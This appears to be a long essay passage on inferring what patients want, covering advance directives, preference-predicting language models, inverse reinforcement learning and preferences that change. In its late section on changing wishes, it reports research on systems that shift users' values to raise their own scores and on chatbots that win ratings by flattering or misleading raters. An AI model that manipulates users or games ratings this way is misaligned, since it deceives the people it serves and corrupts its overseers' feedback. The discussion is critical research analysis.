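Competence can't settle the matter if the person is competent in both states. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, imagine Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. One operation would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer, and a harder one would try to remove it. Ruth fully understands the choice whether her stimulator is on or off. When it's on, her mood is low, and she doesn't think the harder operation is worth the risk and the long recovery. When it's off, she feels able to cope and is more willing to have the harder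 operation.

The paper considers five ways to proceed. Doctors could follow the choice Ruth makes in her usual state, the one in which she will probably live with the result. They could follow her latest choice, as the law generally does, or her earliest, but either rule lets whoever arranges the appointments affect the outcome. They could show her the reasons she gave in the other state and ask her to reconsider, but she will read them with the device either on or off, so she has no neutral state from which to judge. Or they could look for a treatment that she accepts in both states, if one exists.

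Low mood may distort some of Ruth's judgments but not others. If it makes her underestimate her chance of survival, better information should correct the mistake. But if she expects to recover with the stimulator on, her gloomy forecast of how that will feel may be more accurate than the cheerful one.

### Binding oneself in advance

Some people with bipolar disorder want to settle this sort of conflict in advance. In a *self-binding directive*, a person who is well asks doctors to treat her during a future episode even if she refuses at the time. She might ask them to admit her to hospital when she stops sleeping and starts giving away money.

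Such a directive is easier to defend than Margo's because its author recovers, and can then say whether the treatment was right and rewrite the directive. Unlike an infant who grows up to be glad of its upbringing, she also held her view before anyone treated her.

Gergel and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed survey answers from 565 people in the United Kingdom with the condition. Self-binding directives were favoured by 82%, mostly because their thinking was distorted when they were ill, and opposed by 12%. Some opponents thought their wishes when unwell were also valid. Respondents chose to take part, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone with the disorder.

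There is less evidence about what happens when people use self-binding directives. The closest good trial tested psychiatric advance directives in general, which need not bind anyone. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland et al., 2022) describes a trial of 394 patients in France. A randomly chosen group was offered help writing a directive, and the helpers had experienced mental illness themselves. Over the next year, hospitals admitted 27.0% of this group against their will, compared with 39.9% of the others. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the document and how much from the helper, and it didn't test whether doctors should override a refusal.

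Dutch law already provides for self-binding directives. In England, a person with capacity can generally change her mind about treatment, whatever she wrote before. This is awkward for the many people who want help early in an episode, when they may still pass the capacity test. They may have lost their money by the time they fail it.

### Which mind to extrapolate

An extrapolation procedure has to begin with somebody's mind. In these cases, one body offers at least two.

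| Person | One starting mind and its wish | The other starting mind and its wish |
|---|---|---|
| Margo | Signed the directive: no antibiotics | Contented patient: seems to want to go on living |
| Dutch patient | Wrote the request: euthanasia | Nursing-home patient: "not now" |
| Parkinson's patient | Unstimulated: stimulation and the psychiatric ward | Stimulated: perhaps the same |
| Ruth | Stimulator on: simpler operation | Stimulator off: harder operation |
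| Person with bipolar disorder | Well: treatment during an episode | Manic: no treatment |

Yudkowsky's four changes would remove some of these conflicts. If the younger Margo learned how happy she would be, she might tear up the directive. But facts alone won't change her mind if she objects to the condition itself. Suppose a procedure scores the antibiotics by their effect on Margo's life as a whole, which is −10, and by the pleasure they make possible, which is +6. If w is the weight that the starting mind gives to her life as a whole, the total is

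−10w + 6(1 − w)

and the procedure recommends antibiotics when w is below 6/16, or 0.375. The younger Margo might set w at 0.8, which gives −6.8. The present Margo has no view of her life as a whole, so her w is 0 and the total is +6. Both calculations use the same facts, and thinking faster doesn't change the weight.

Averaging the two minds would still require someone to decide how much weight each gets. In this example, the procedure recommends the antibiotics if the younger Margo's weight is below about 47%. The procedure could instead treat the conflict as muddle and leave the question open, as Yudkowsky wanted in doubtful cases. But the pneumonia would go untreated in the meantime, so leaving the question open has much the same effect as following the directive.

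Extrapolating from the present Margo is also a problem because it means giving back abilities she has lost. If the procedure restores her memories and old concerns along with her intelligence, it more or less rebuilds the woman who signed the directive. If it restores only her intelligence, it creates a brilliant stranger who likes painting the same picture, much like the super-infant. Jaworska's patients are easier to extrapolate because they still have values for a procedure to build on.

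CEV may favour the present mind without anyone deciding that it should. It extrapolates the people alive when it runs, perhaps from readouts of their brains. By then, the Margo who signed exists only in documents and other people's memories. For someone with bipolar disorder, the starting mind would depend on the date of the readout. For the Parkinson's patient, it would depend on whether his stimulator was on that day.

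## Patients who cannot communicate

Margo and the man with Parkinson's disease each gave their doctors two sets of wishes to consider, but other patients give them none. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stopped early one morning. An ambulance crew revived her, but her brain had gone too long without oxygen. Six months later she is in a *persistent vegetative state*, in which a person is awake at times but shows no sign of awareness, and she depends on artificial feeding. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

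In medicine, people try to work out what a patient like S would choose, and this is the closest existing practice to extrapolating a real person's volition. Most US states tell doctors to ask a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, who is told to decide as the patient would have decided. This standard is called *substituted judgment*. (English law, as in Mr B's case, uses the patient's best interests instead.) *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two parts of substituted judgment, the question of what the patient would decide if she had the capacity and the moral claim that doctors should act on the answer.

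An S who could decide would not be in a vegetative state, so the question is about a version of S who never exists, like the Fred who knew where the diamond was. Her husband has to imagine her clear-headed enough to think about her condition, and then choose for the S who is in it.

### How well relatives predict

Nobody can check a surrogate's answer with an unconscious patient, so researchers test surrogates on people who can still speak for themselves. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine for months, with little prospect of waking. The patient says whether doctors should try to restart her heart if it stops, and the surrogate separately predicts her answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarize their 2006 review of 16 such studies, which covered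 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 predictions. The surrogates' predictions were correct about 68% of the time.

Flipping a coin would give the right answer to half of yes-or-no questions, so 68% is better than chance, although *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims otherwise. A tougher comparison is with someone who knows nothing about the patient and always gives the most popular answer. Shalowitz and colleagues tried this with a rule based on American surveys. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise that she doesn't. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier, which would explain why both scores are above 68%.

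On average, people who had known the patient for years predicted the patient's wishes no better than a rule that ignores who the patient is. The averages don't show whether the people and the rule were right about the same patients. A husband's knowledge of his wife should matter most when her wishes are unusual, because those are the cases where the rule fails.

Surrogates whom patients chose were no better at predicting the patients' wishes than those the law assigned, and discussing those wishes beforehand made no measurable difference. Several studies found that doctors did even worse. In real decisions, some relatives may not be trying to predict the patient's wishes at all. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences.

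### Two kinds of predictor

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the simple rule into a proposal for a *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they wanted to survey many people about their age, religion, education, health, attitudes and experiences, and about which treatments they would want in various hypothetical situations. A statistical model would then learn which characteristics go with which choices. For S, a doctor would enter her characteristics and condition, and the model might return a 70% probability that she would refuse further feeding. That probability would be based on what survey participants like her said they would want.

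Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, propose a *personalized patient preference predictor*, or P4, that would learn mainly from data about S herself. Developers would *fine-tune* a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, by training it further on a smaller, specialized set of texts. These could include her emails, blog posts and social media, her medical records, transcripts of her conversations with doctors, and her answers to questionnaires or to games that make players trade one value against another. If there was too little material from her, her family and friends could answer questions about her. Developers could train the model more often on her medical answers than on her shopping history, so that the medical answers influence it more.

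The P4 would predict which treatment S would choose, how she would want other people to make the decision (for example, how much say her parents should have), and how strongly and confidently she would hold these views. It might predict from her emails that she would want the feeding to continue even if most young women would not.

Both designs learn from examples of the right answer, and it isn't obvious what those examples should be. A post on a BMJ blog describes developers who faced this problem when planning a system to predict whether a patient wants resuscitation. They could train it on the decision recorded in the patient's file, the decision she would have wanted recorded, or the decision she and a doctor would have reached after a proper discussion.

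Becker's *A randomized trial of shared decision-making in code status discussions* compared ordinary conversations about resuscitation with ones led by doctors who had been given training, a checklist and a decision aid, partly to find out whether a better conversation changes what patients decide. If it does, the decision in a patient's file depends partly on how well a doctor explained the choice. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues analysed a survey of 1,469 older adults in Switzerland and warn that people often know little about how many patients survive resuscitation, so their stated wishes may rest on false beliefs. A system that learns from such statements would learn to act on any mistakes behind them, as it would if it gave Fred box A.

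### Tests of the predictors

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first working predictor of this kind built with machine learning, though it doesn't use a language model. The researchers trained it on answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in the same long-running survey that Meier and Vilpert used. They built one version from demographics, another from information hospitals probably have on file, and a third from richer information about the person's preferences. All three were better than a person's own partner at predicting whether that person would want resuscitation.

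Other researchers have tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023, on *synthetic patients*, simulated people whose choices a computer generates from real patients' answers. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues based theirs on people who had had cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, limits on health and cost. GPT-4 saw 28 of the choices and predicted the other 20. In a separate experiment, it was right 53% of the time after seeing five choices and 64% after ten, and improved little after that. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* describes a similar test in which synthetic patients chose between two donor kidneys.

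| Test | Predictor | Patients | Accuracy | Human predictions for the same patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shalowitz and colleagues | Simple rule | Participants in earlier studies | 78.5% | Surrogates: 78.4% |
| *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* | Machine learning on survey answers | 1,811 survey participants | Up to 70.6% | Partners did worse |
| Cheng and colleagues | GPT-4, shown 28 earlier choices | 50 synthetic patients | 70.5% (fixed examples), 69.9% (random examples) | None reported |
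| *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* | GPT-4, shown one or three earlier choices | 605 synthetic patients | 75.5% (one), 78.2% (three) | None reported |

The Swiss result is the most informative because partners and the machine predicted the same real people's answers to the same question. The other rows are not directly comparable with it, or with the 68% for relatives, because the questions differ in difficulty. Synthetic patients are also easier to study than real ones because their choices come from a formula plus some randomness. GPT-4 therefore always has a pattern to find, whereas S may never have had a consistent attitude to tubes.

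None of these systems read a patient's own emails. The P4's inventors acknowledge in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) that they have not yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype. A team in Singapore is building one that learns from people's responses to structured scenarios, according to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*. Newer language models may predict better than GPT-4 did, but that needs testing on real people.

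### What an accuracy figure can mean

All the tests with real people compare predictions with what healthy, or at least competent, people say about an imagined illness. Checking predictions against real decisions is much harder. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* describes a University of Washington project led by Ahmad, who can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. Patients who recover are an unusual group, and Earp and colleagues point out that the illness may have changed what they want.

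Preferences also change without any illness. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their minds about end-of-life care in ways that nobody could predict. Suppose a system matches 70% of people's answers to a yes-or-no question today, and 30% of people later switch, whether or not the system was right about them. It will match only 58% of the later answers, since 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

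The figure is even harder to interpret if S never formed a wish. If a researcher had asked her at 25 to answer yes or no to artificial feeding, she would have given an answer. But she might have made up her mind on the spot, and said the opposite a week later after talking to her husband. So there is no single fact about what she would have chosen unless we specify who explains the options to her and how long she has to think. A system that predicts her answer correctly hasn't thereby found out what she wanted.

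If a P4 gives a 60% probability that S would refuse the feeding, that figure could mean different things. She may have had a firm view that the system can't identify with confidence. She may have been undecided, so that she would refuse in 60% of the conversations she could have had, which Yudkowsky calls spread. Or the system may have almost no information about her, and the 60% may be the share of similar women who would refuse. More of her emails would help if she had a firm view, but no amount of data would settle the matter if she was undecided.

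An overall accuracy score mixes patients who have firm wishes with patients who don't. If half of all patients have firm wishes and the other half would choose at random between two options, even a perfect predictor is right only 75% of the time, because it can match only half of the random answers. A score of 70% could therefore come from a mediocre predictor of firm wishes or an excellent predictor of people who mostly don't have any. Researchers could find out which by asking the same people twice and counting how often they contradict themselves.

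Earp and colleagues want the P4 to report its uncertainty, partly because language models tend to sound confident even without good evidence. For a patient with no settled wish, an accurate report would be that there is nothing definite to predict. Doctors would then have to base their decision on something else, such as her best interests, and would presumably keep feeding her in the meantime.

### Reasons, old evidence and consent

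Critics of the original predictor object that S's age and education are not her reasons for accepting or refusing treatment. Even if 90% of young women would refuse the feeding, respecting her means acting on her own values. Earp and colleagues reply that people don't hold relatives to this standard. If S had told her husband that she would want a feeding tube, he could report this without knowing why, and nobody would accuse him of disrespecting her.

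That reply works for a wish S expressed, but a demographic predictor isn't based on any such wish. The P4 is meant to fix this by using her own words, but Marchegiani's *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that it can't. If S left good evidence of her wishes, people can read it themselves without a predictor. If she didn't, the model will fill the gaps with patterns from other people's text, and the result will only look personal.

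The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. There may be no time to search 20 years of messages for evidence, and a grieving family may miss what several weak hints add up to. In one example that Earp and colleagues repeat, a P4 cites a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as his friend's father was after a stroke. His family could read that email and judge how seriously he meant it. But the example mainly supports a system that finds evidence and shows it to people, which is less ambitious than a digital twin that answers for him.

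Group patterns can also reflect more than preferences. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine. A predictor might correctly forecast that a Black patient would want resuscitation, when he mainly wanted a doctor he could trust to treat him properly. Leaving race out of the data might not help, because other information can stand in for it.

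Even personal data describe the patient before she became ill. S wrote her messages as a healthy woman in her twenties, often for an audience, and people present themselves on social media as they would like to be seen. Earp and colleagues answer that people also perform for their doctors and families when they plan their care, and that a P4 could leave out social media. They are right that relatives and advance directives have the same weakness. With dementia, old evidence can conflict with what the patient seems to want now, but S shows no present wishes, so old evidence may be all there is.

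Another objection is that even a correct prediction isn't consent. If a neighbour correctly guesses that you would lend him your car, he still doesn't have your permission to take it. This objection is weaker than it seems, because S can't consent to anything, including the feeding she now receives. It is stronger when the predictor displaces somebody she would have trusted to decide. Patients can care about who decides as well as what the decision is, although Earp and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.8% of patients still put their family's involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know what the patient wants.

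The best reply is to ask people in advance. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that the P4 draft a person's advance directive while she is well, so that she can correct and sign it. Her signature would turn the prediction into her own decision. But most people never write a directive, and a healthy 26-year-old is especially unlikely to. If S never agreed to let anyone train a model on her private messages, somebody else has to give permission, and her husband and parents may disagree about that too.

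### Patients who may be aware

All of these methods assume that S has no wishes now, which is probably false for some patients who seem to be in her condition. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* describes a test in which researchers ask a patient to imagine playing tennis, and then visiting her home, while they scan her brain with *functional magnetic resonance imaging* (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. If her brain activity changes on command as healthy volunteers' does, she has probably heard the instructions, understood them and chosen to follow them. In the first large study, about 10% of patients in a vegetative state could do this reliably. Doctors call this condition *cognitive motor dissociation*.

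In 2010, Martin Monti and colleagues used the same method to communicate with a patient who had been diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. He imagined playing tennis for one answer and moving around a familiar place for the other, and correctly answered five out of six yes-or-no questions about his life.

In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) report a much larger study of 353 adults with brain injuries at six centres. They used fMRI, *electroencephalography* (EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp) or both. Of the 241 patients who showed no response to spoken commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed commands in the scanner or on EEG.

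Later writers sometimes overstate this result. *Can she hear me?* gives a figure of up to one in four for patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, but the 241 patients also included people who showed some awareness at the bedside, for example by following a moving object with their eyes. Bodien and colleagues' percentages imply that about 140 of the 241 were in a coma or a vegetative state, and that about 28 of those (20%) followed commands. The patients were also not a random sample, because many had survived for months and could reach a specialist centre. The rate varied from 2% to 45% between centres.

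On the other hand, the tests miss many people who are aware. Of the 112 patients who visibly followed commands at the bedside, only 43 (38%) did so on fMRI or EEG, perhaps because imagining a tennis game for minutes takes more memory and concentration than squeezing a hand. If the tests missed the same share of aware patients in both groups and never gave a false positive, about 65% of the 241 would be aware (0.25 / 0.38). This is a guess, since the two groups differ in other ways, but 25% could easily be too low.

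If S has a hidden ability to follow commands and her doctor enters "vegetative state" as her condition, the prediction will be about the wrong condition, even if it is right about her values. Many Americans say they would not want life-saving treatment if they could never again reason, remember or communicate. In one survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of 1,311 adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A patient who can imagine tennis on request is not in that situation. She can remember an instruction long enough to follow it, and she might be able to communicate with the right equipment. Patients like her also tend to recover faster and further.

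Following a command doesn't show what S wants, though. A single "yes" to a question about her feeding wouldn't show that she had understood the consequences and weighed them, as the English test of capacity requires. But it would be a reason to ask her again, in different words and on different days, before relying on emails she wrote in her twenties. If the scanner detects no response, her family will have learned little, because it also detected none in most of the patients who visibly followed commands.

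## Ambiguous wishes and what behaviour can reveal

Even a perfect prediction of what a patient would choose may not reveal what the patient wants. Leo is an imaginary man who can speak and act for himself. Every month his clinic offers him an injection against a serious illness, and he refuses it. He may dislike the injection more than he fears the illness. He may want the injection but panic when he sees the needle. Or he may have no view and refuse out of habit.

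Engineers can infer wishes from behaviour using *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine watches someone act and works out a *reward function*, numbers for how much the person values each action in each situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such methods already help to guide self-driving vehicles on roads they have not driven before. These methods need some assumption about how people turn wishes into actions, and Leo's case shows how much the inferred wishes depend on it.

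### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the explanation of behaviour into two parts. The reward function R describes what the person wants. The *planner* p turns those wants into actions, and it includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The result is a *policy*, π, which lists what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person if

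p(R) = π

The machine in their setting already has a perfect description of π, so further observation would add nothing. They prove that every possible reward function still fits π, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π.

At least three pairs fit Leo.

| Reading of Leo | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, dislikes the injection | 0 | 1 | Picks the higher value |
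| Perfectly mistaken, wants the injection | 0 | −1 | Picks the lower value |
| Indifferent, with a fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Always refuses |

To help the rational Leo, the machine should stop offering the injection, but to help the mistaken Leo, it should give it to him. The choice makes no difference to the indifferent Leo. (Whether something with no wishes counts as an agent is a separate problem.) If the machine assigns equal probability to the rational and mistaken readings, withholding the injection has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as giving it. Leo's years of consistent refusals provide no reason to favour either reading.

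No observation of Leo, however much of his life it covers, can rule out that he is perfectly mistaken and always acts against his own wishes, although nobody would believe this about a real person. He steps back from traffic, which suggests that he generally gets what he wants, but a perfectly mistaken Leo would also step back, because he wants to be hit. Leo also says that he hates needles, but speaking is an action too, so a perfectly mistaken Leo would say the opposite of what he wants.

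Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious than this one. Some disappear once the machine has watched a person in enough different environments, but this one doesn't. Doubling all of Leo's values changes none of his choices, so it doesn't matter which scale the machine uses. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result to show that, whatever the machine does, there is a reward function it can't rule out under which it falls short of the best action by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

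### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Any pair that fits Leo can generate his policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that policy. The programs for the three readings in the table are only slightly longer than that description. For the rational reading, the program describes what Leo does and adds a line that assigns a value of 1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else. All three readings are therefore among the simplest explanations of his behaviour.

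A more sensible reading is that Leo wants protection from the illness but is afraid of needles. The program for this reading also has to specify how strong the fear is and when it outweighs that wish. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible readings are more complex than the three crude ones, but they don't prove it. They point to an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would have to include many details like this. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

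Someone could design a programming language in which a single character stands for the sensible reading, which would make that reading the simplest. But the designer would already have to know which reading is right.

Even if sensible readings turn out to be simple, another result from Armstrong and Mindermann shows that simplicity can't distinguish Leo's wishes from their exact opposites. If we reverse both the planner and the reward function in any pair that fits Leo, the new pair describes someone who wants the opposite and always aims at the opposite of what he wants. His behaviour stays the same, and the program for the new pair is hardly any longer.

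### Assumptions that restore an answer

People judge one another's wishes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and call these *normative assumptions*. A machine would also need some normative assumptions to judge people's wishes.

The most common one in machine learning is that people tend to choose what they want, and do so more reliably when they want it more. In this model, known as *Boltzmann rationality*, the probability of a choice c is proportional to

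exp(β U(c))

where U(c) is how much the person values c, and β is how reliably they choose well. Suppose Leo refuses nine times out of ten. Then β multiplied by the difference in value between refusing and accepting must equal ln 9, or about 2.2. If β is 1, he values refusing 2.2 points more than accepting. If β is −1, he values it 2.2 points less. Researchers assume that β is positive, which excludes the perfectly mistaken Leo. But if Leo wants the injection and panics every time, the machine will treat each panic as further evidence that he doesn't want it.

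Even if Leo makes no mistakes, his behaviour may not fully reveal what he values, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. Suppose he values arriving at the clinic at 5 and leaving it at −5. As long as every visit ends, these cancel out, and he behaves like someone who values both at 0. The difference would matter to a doctor deciding whether to admit him permanently. Researchers have to add an assumption to settle such cases. One that works, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is that some known way of behaving has an expected reward of zero in every situation. For Leo, that might be staying at home and doing nothing, but watching him could not confirm the assumption.

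Another approach is to measure people's mistakes where their goals are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that estimated drivers' skill by assuming they did not want to hit obstacles. A clinic could similarly estimate Leo's fear from blood tests that he asked for and then avoided. It would have to assume that he really wanted the tests and that his fear affects both choices in the same way. The paper also warns that conclusions about people's wishes can be very sensitive to errors in the model of their behaviour.

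Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that many apparent mistakes are a sensible use of limited time and attention. A machine that assumed this would give more weight to choices people make after long thought, so a letter that Leo spent a week writing would count for more than a refusal he gave in two seconds. They think this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The assumption makes the perfectly mistaken Leo very implausible, since nobody saves effort by working out the best option and then taking the worst. But Leo may have spent the week worrying, in which case the letter might express his fear better than the quick refusal did.

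A machine could also look inside the person, perhaps with the kind of brain readout that Yudkowsky imagined. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, a poker player with a full house who calls her opponent's bet. Only four tens would beat her. She may want to win money and have calculated that four tens are unlikely. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the tens. Her call fits both explanations, but her reasoning would be different in each. If Alice were a computer program with clearly named variables, anyone could see whether she was estimating from the cards or from his manner. Brains have no such names, so anyone reading one has to interpret what its parts represent.

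Even if a scan shows that fear drives Leo's refusals, the machine still has to decide whether avoiding the fear is one of the things Leo wants or whether the fear is stopping him from getting what he wants. This is much like the question about the depressed patient who refused electroconvulsive therapy out of terror. Whoever chooses between these assumptions is judging which of Leo's acts express him, and more data about his behaviour can't settle that judgment. Some judgments are still better than others. Almost everyone would agree to assume that Leo's words are usually honest, and the clinic can then learn a lot by asking him whether he would like help with the fear.

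### People who are still learning

Leo might also refuse because he does not yet know what the injection is like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what a machine can infer from someone who is still discovering what they like. In one example, a user of a film service tries several genres before deciding that she enjoys thrillers most.

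The first assumption is only that the user's average loss from poor choices shrinks toward zero over time. The machine can then do almost as well as she does by guessing that her latest choice is her favourite. But it can't find out how much she values everything else. If she settles on thrillers, she might like comedies nearly as much or find them unbearable. For any method of estimating values, there is some user who fits this assumption but for whom the total error keeps growing in proportion to time.

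The machine can learn more under the stronger assumption that the user's choices eventually follow the Boltzmann formula with a known β and that her values add up to a known total. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that it can then estimate all of her values from how often she picks each genre. If β is 1 and she watches thrillers on 73% of evenings and comedies on 27%, she values thrillers about 1 point more than comedies. Her imperfect choices help, because if she never watched a comedy, the machine couldn't measure how much more she values thrillers.

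Both versions assume that she has fixed tastes and is gradually discovering them. They don't cover someone whose tastes change.

### Circular preferences

Some people's preferences can't be put in order. An example on Arbital is someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No reward function fits these choices, because the value of onions would have to be higher than itself. Condorcet found the same kind of cycle in the combined preferences of groups of voters. In Yudkowsky's terms, a cycle within one person is a kind of muddle. Experimenters can produce one by choosing three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality.

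A machine that grants every request could harm this person. If they start with onions, they might pay 10p to swap to mushrooms, 10p to swap to pineapple, and 10p to get the onions back. They would then have the same slice and 30p less. Some philosophers use examples like this, called *money pumps*, to argue that circular preferences are irrational, but that doesn't help anyone decide which topping to serve.

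Arbital suggests four ways to help:

- Offer all three toppings at once and serve whichever the person picks.
- Measure how much they enjoy each topping and serve the one they enjoy most.
- Let them choose for themselves, and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.
- Work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If this depends heavily on how someone explains it, use one of the other three.

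It would be less helpful to refuse to deal with the person, or to serve green peppers because they are the helper's own favourite. The helper also shouldn't give a vegetarian pepperoni because it would taste best to them. This example limits the method based on enjoyment, since a conviction can outweigh pleasure.

The four methods can give different answers. Someone might pick mushrooms from the full menu but enjoy pineapple most, and a helper would have to decide whether the choice or the enjoyment matters more. With pizza, leaving people to choose is a good default because the stakes are low. It is less useful for a patient who prefers surgery to drugs, drugs to waiting, and waiting to surgery. Leaving him alone means he waits, although he would rather have the drugs. Asking him to choose from all three at once is probably better, provided his choice doesn't depend on how the doctor presents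 them.

### Wishes that the system changes

A system can also change the wishes it is trying to satisfy. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Bob, who uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories. At first he hates the idea and values each showing at −100. One showing makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further showing at +100. Suppose the system runs for ten days and showing him nothing is always worth 0.

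| Whose values count | Conspiracy theories every day | None |
|---|---|---|
| Bob before any showing | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as he is on each day | −100 + 9 × 100 = +800 | 0 |

Before Bob has seen any of this material, he wants the system never to show it to him, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. Once he becomes one, he wants to see it every day. Judging each day by his wishes on that day favours converting him whenever the system runs for more than two days, even though it looks like a fair compromise. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximize clicks over time do something similar, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

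Relying on Bob's final view is worse still, because a system would then convert him even if it had only one day. They compare this with the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings. The raters judge an answer after reading it, so a chatbot can score well by flattering or misleading them.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, relying on his initial view will keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Relying on initial views can also push people into lives they dislike. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will dislike the life once he has it. A system that followed his initial wishes would make him a poet and keep him one.

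Most people will side with the earlier Bob. Carroll and colleagues point out that this intuition depends on the story, because the same mathematics could describe a change that most people would welcome. For example, someone might hate opera until a friend made him sit through one. The mathematics alone doesn't show whether the change was education or manipulation.

Armstrong and Mindermann's framework leads to the same difficulty. Once Bob has changed, his clicks fit a rational man with new wishes, but they also fit a man with his old wishes whose planner the system has broken. A machine that is unsure which is right can even have a reason to change him. Suppose the best life by Bob's old wishes scores 50. The machine could give him new wishes that are very easy to satisfy, so that his life scores 1,000 by the new wishes and 45 by the old ones. Even with only a 1% chance that the new wishes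 are the ones that count, changing him has an expected score of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 45 = 54.55, compared with 50 for leaving him as he is.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a very cautious rule. The system may act only if every version of Bob that it could bring about thinks the result is at least as good as having no system. This resembles the veto Cederborg considered, except that the veto belongs to one man's possible selves instead of the members of a population. It has the same weakness, because the only policy it allows in Bob's case is to do nothing.

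They compare eight standards and find that each one either permits harmful influence in some cases or is too cautious. CEV falls under a standard that treats one set of wishes as correct, so someone has to choose the set. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends whose wishes are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

As *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues, people form preferences partly through their dealings with a system. A system that satisfies their stated preferences may therefore have respected their choices or shaped what they want, and watching whether users are satisfied won't reveal which.

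### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that researchers should stop treating preferences as the foundation of AI alignment. People usually have reasons for preferring one thing to another, which a ranking of their preferences leaves out. If Leo refuses the injection because of the needle, he would probably accept the same medicine as a nasal spray, but not if he refuses because he distrusts the manufacturer. His refusal looks the same in both cases, so a machine can't predict from it whether he would accept the spray.

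They also argue that some options have no ranking. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither and still not think they are equally good. A system that scores every option with a single number has to rank them anyway, and might then steer her toward the option with the higher score.

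Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align each AI system with standards that suit its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant. It should allow for uncertainty about what the user wants, and it should not pretend to know which of two incomparable options is better. It should understand the values behind a request, leave room for those values to change without manipulating them, and refuse to harm other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something like this without describing it that way. When companies ask raters whether a chatbot's answer is helpful, harmless and truthful, they are asking whether it meets a standard, not what the raters want for themselves.

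*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up this criticism. It adds that current methods of training language models on preferences treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging, even when the methods are meant to allow for different values.

The proposal works well for Leo. A good assistant would ask why he keeps refusing, mention the nasal spray if there is one, and leave the decision to him. It could do all this without knowing his reward function.

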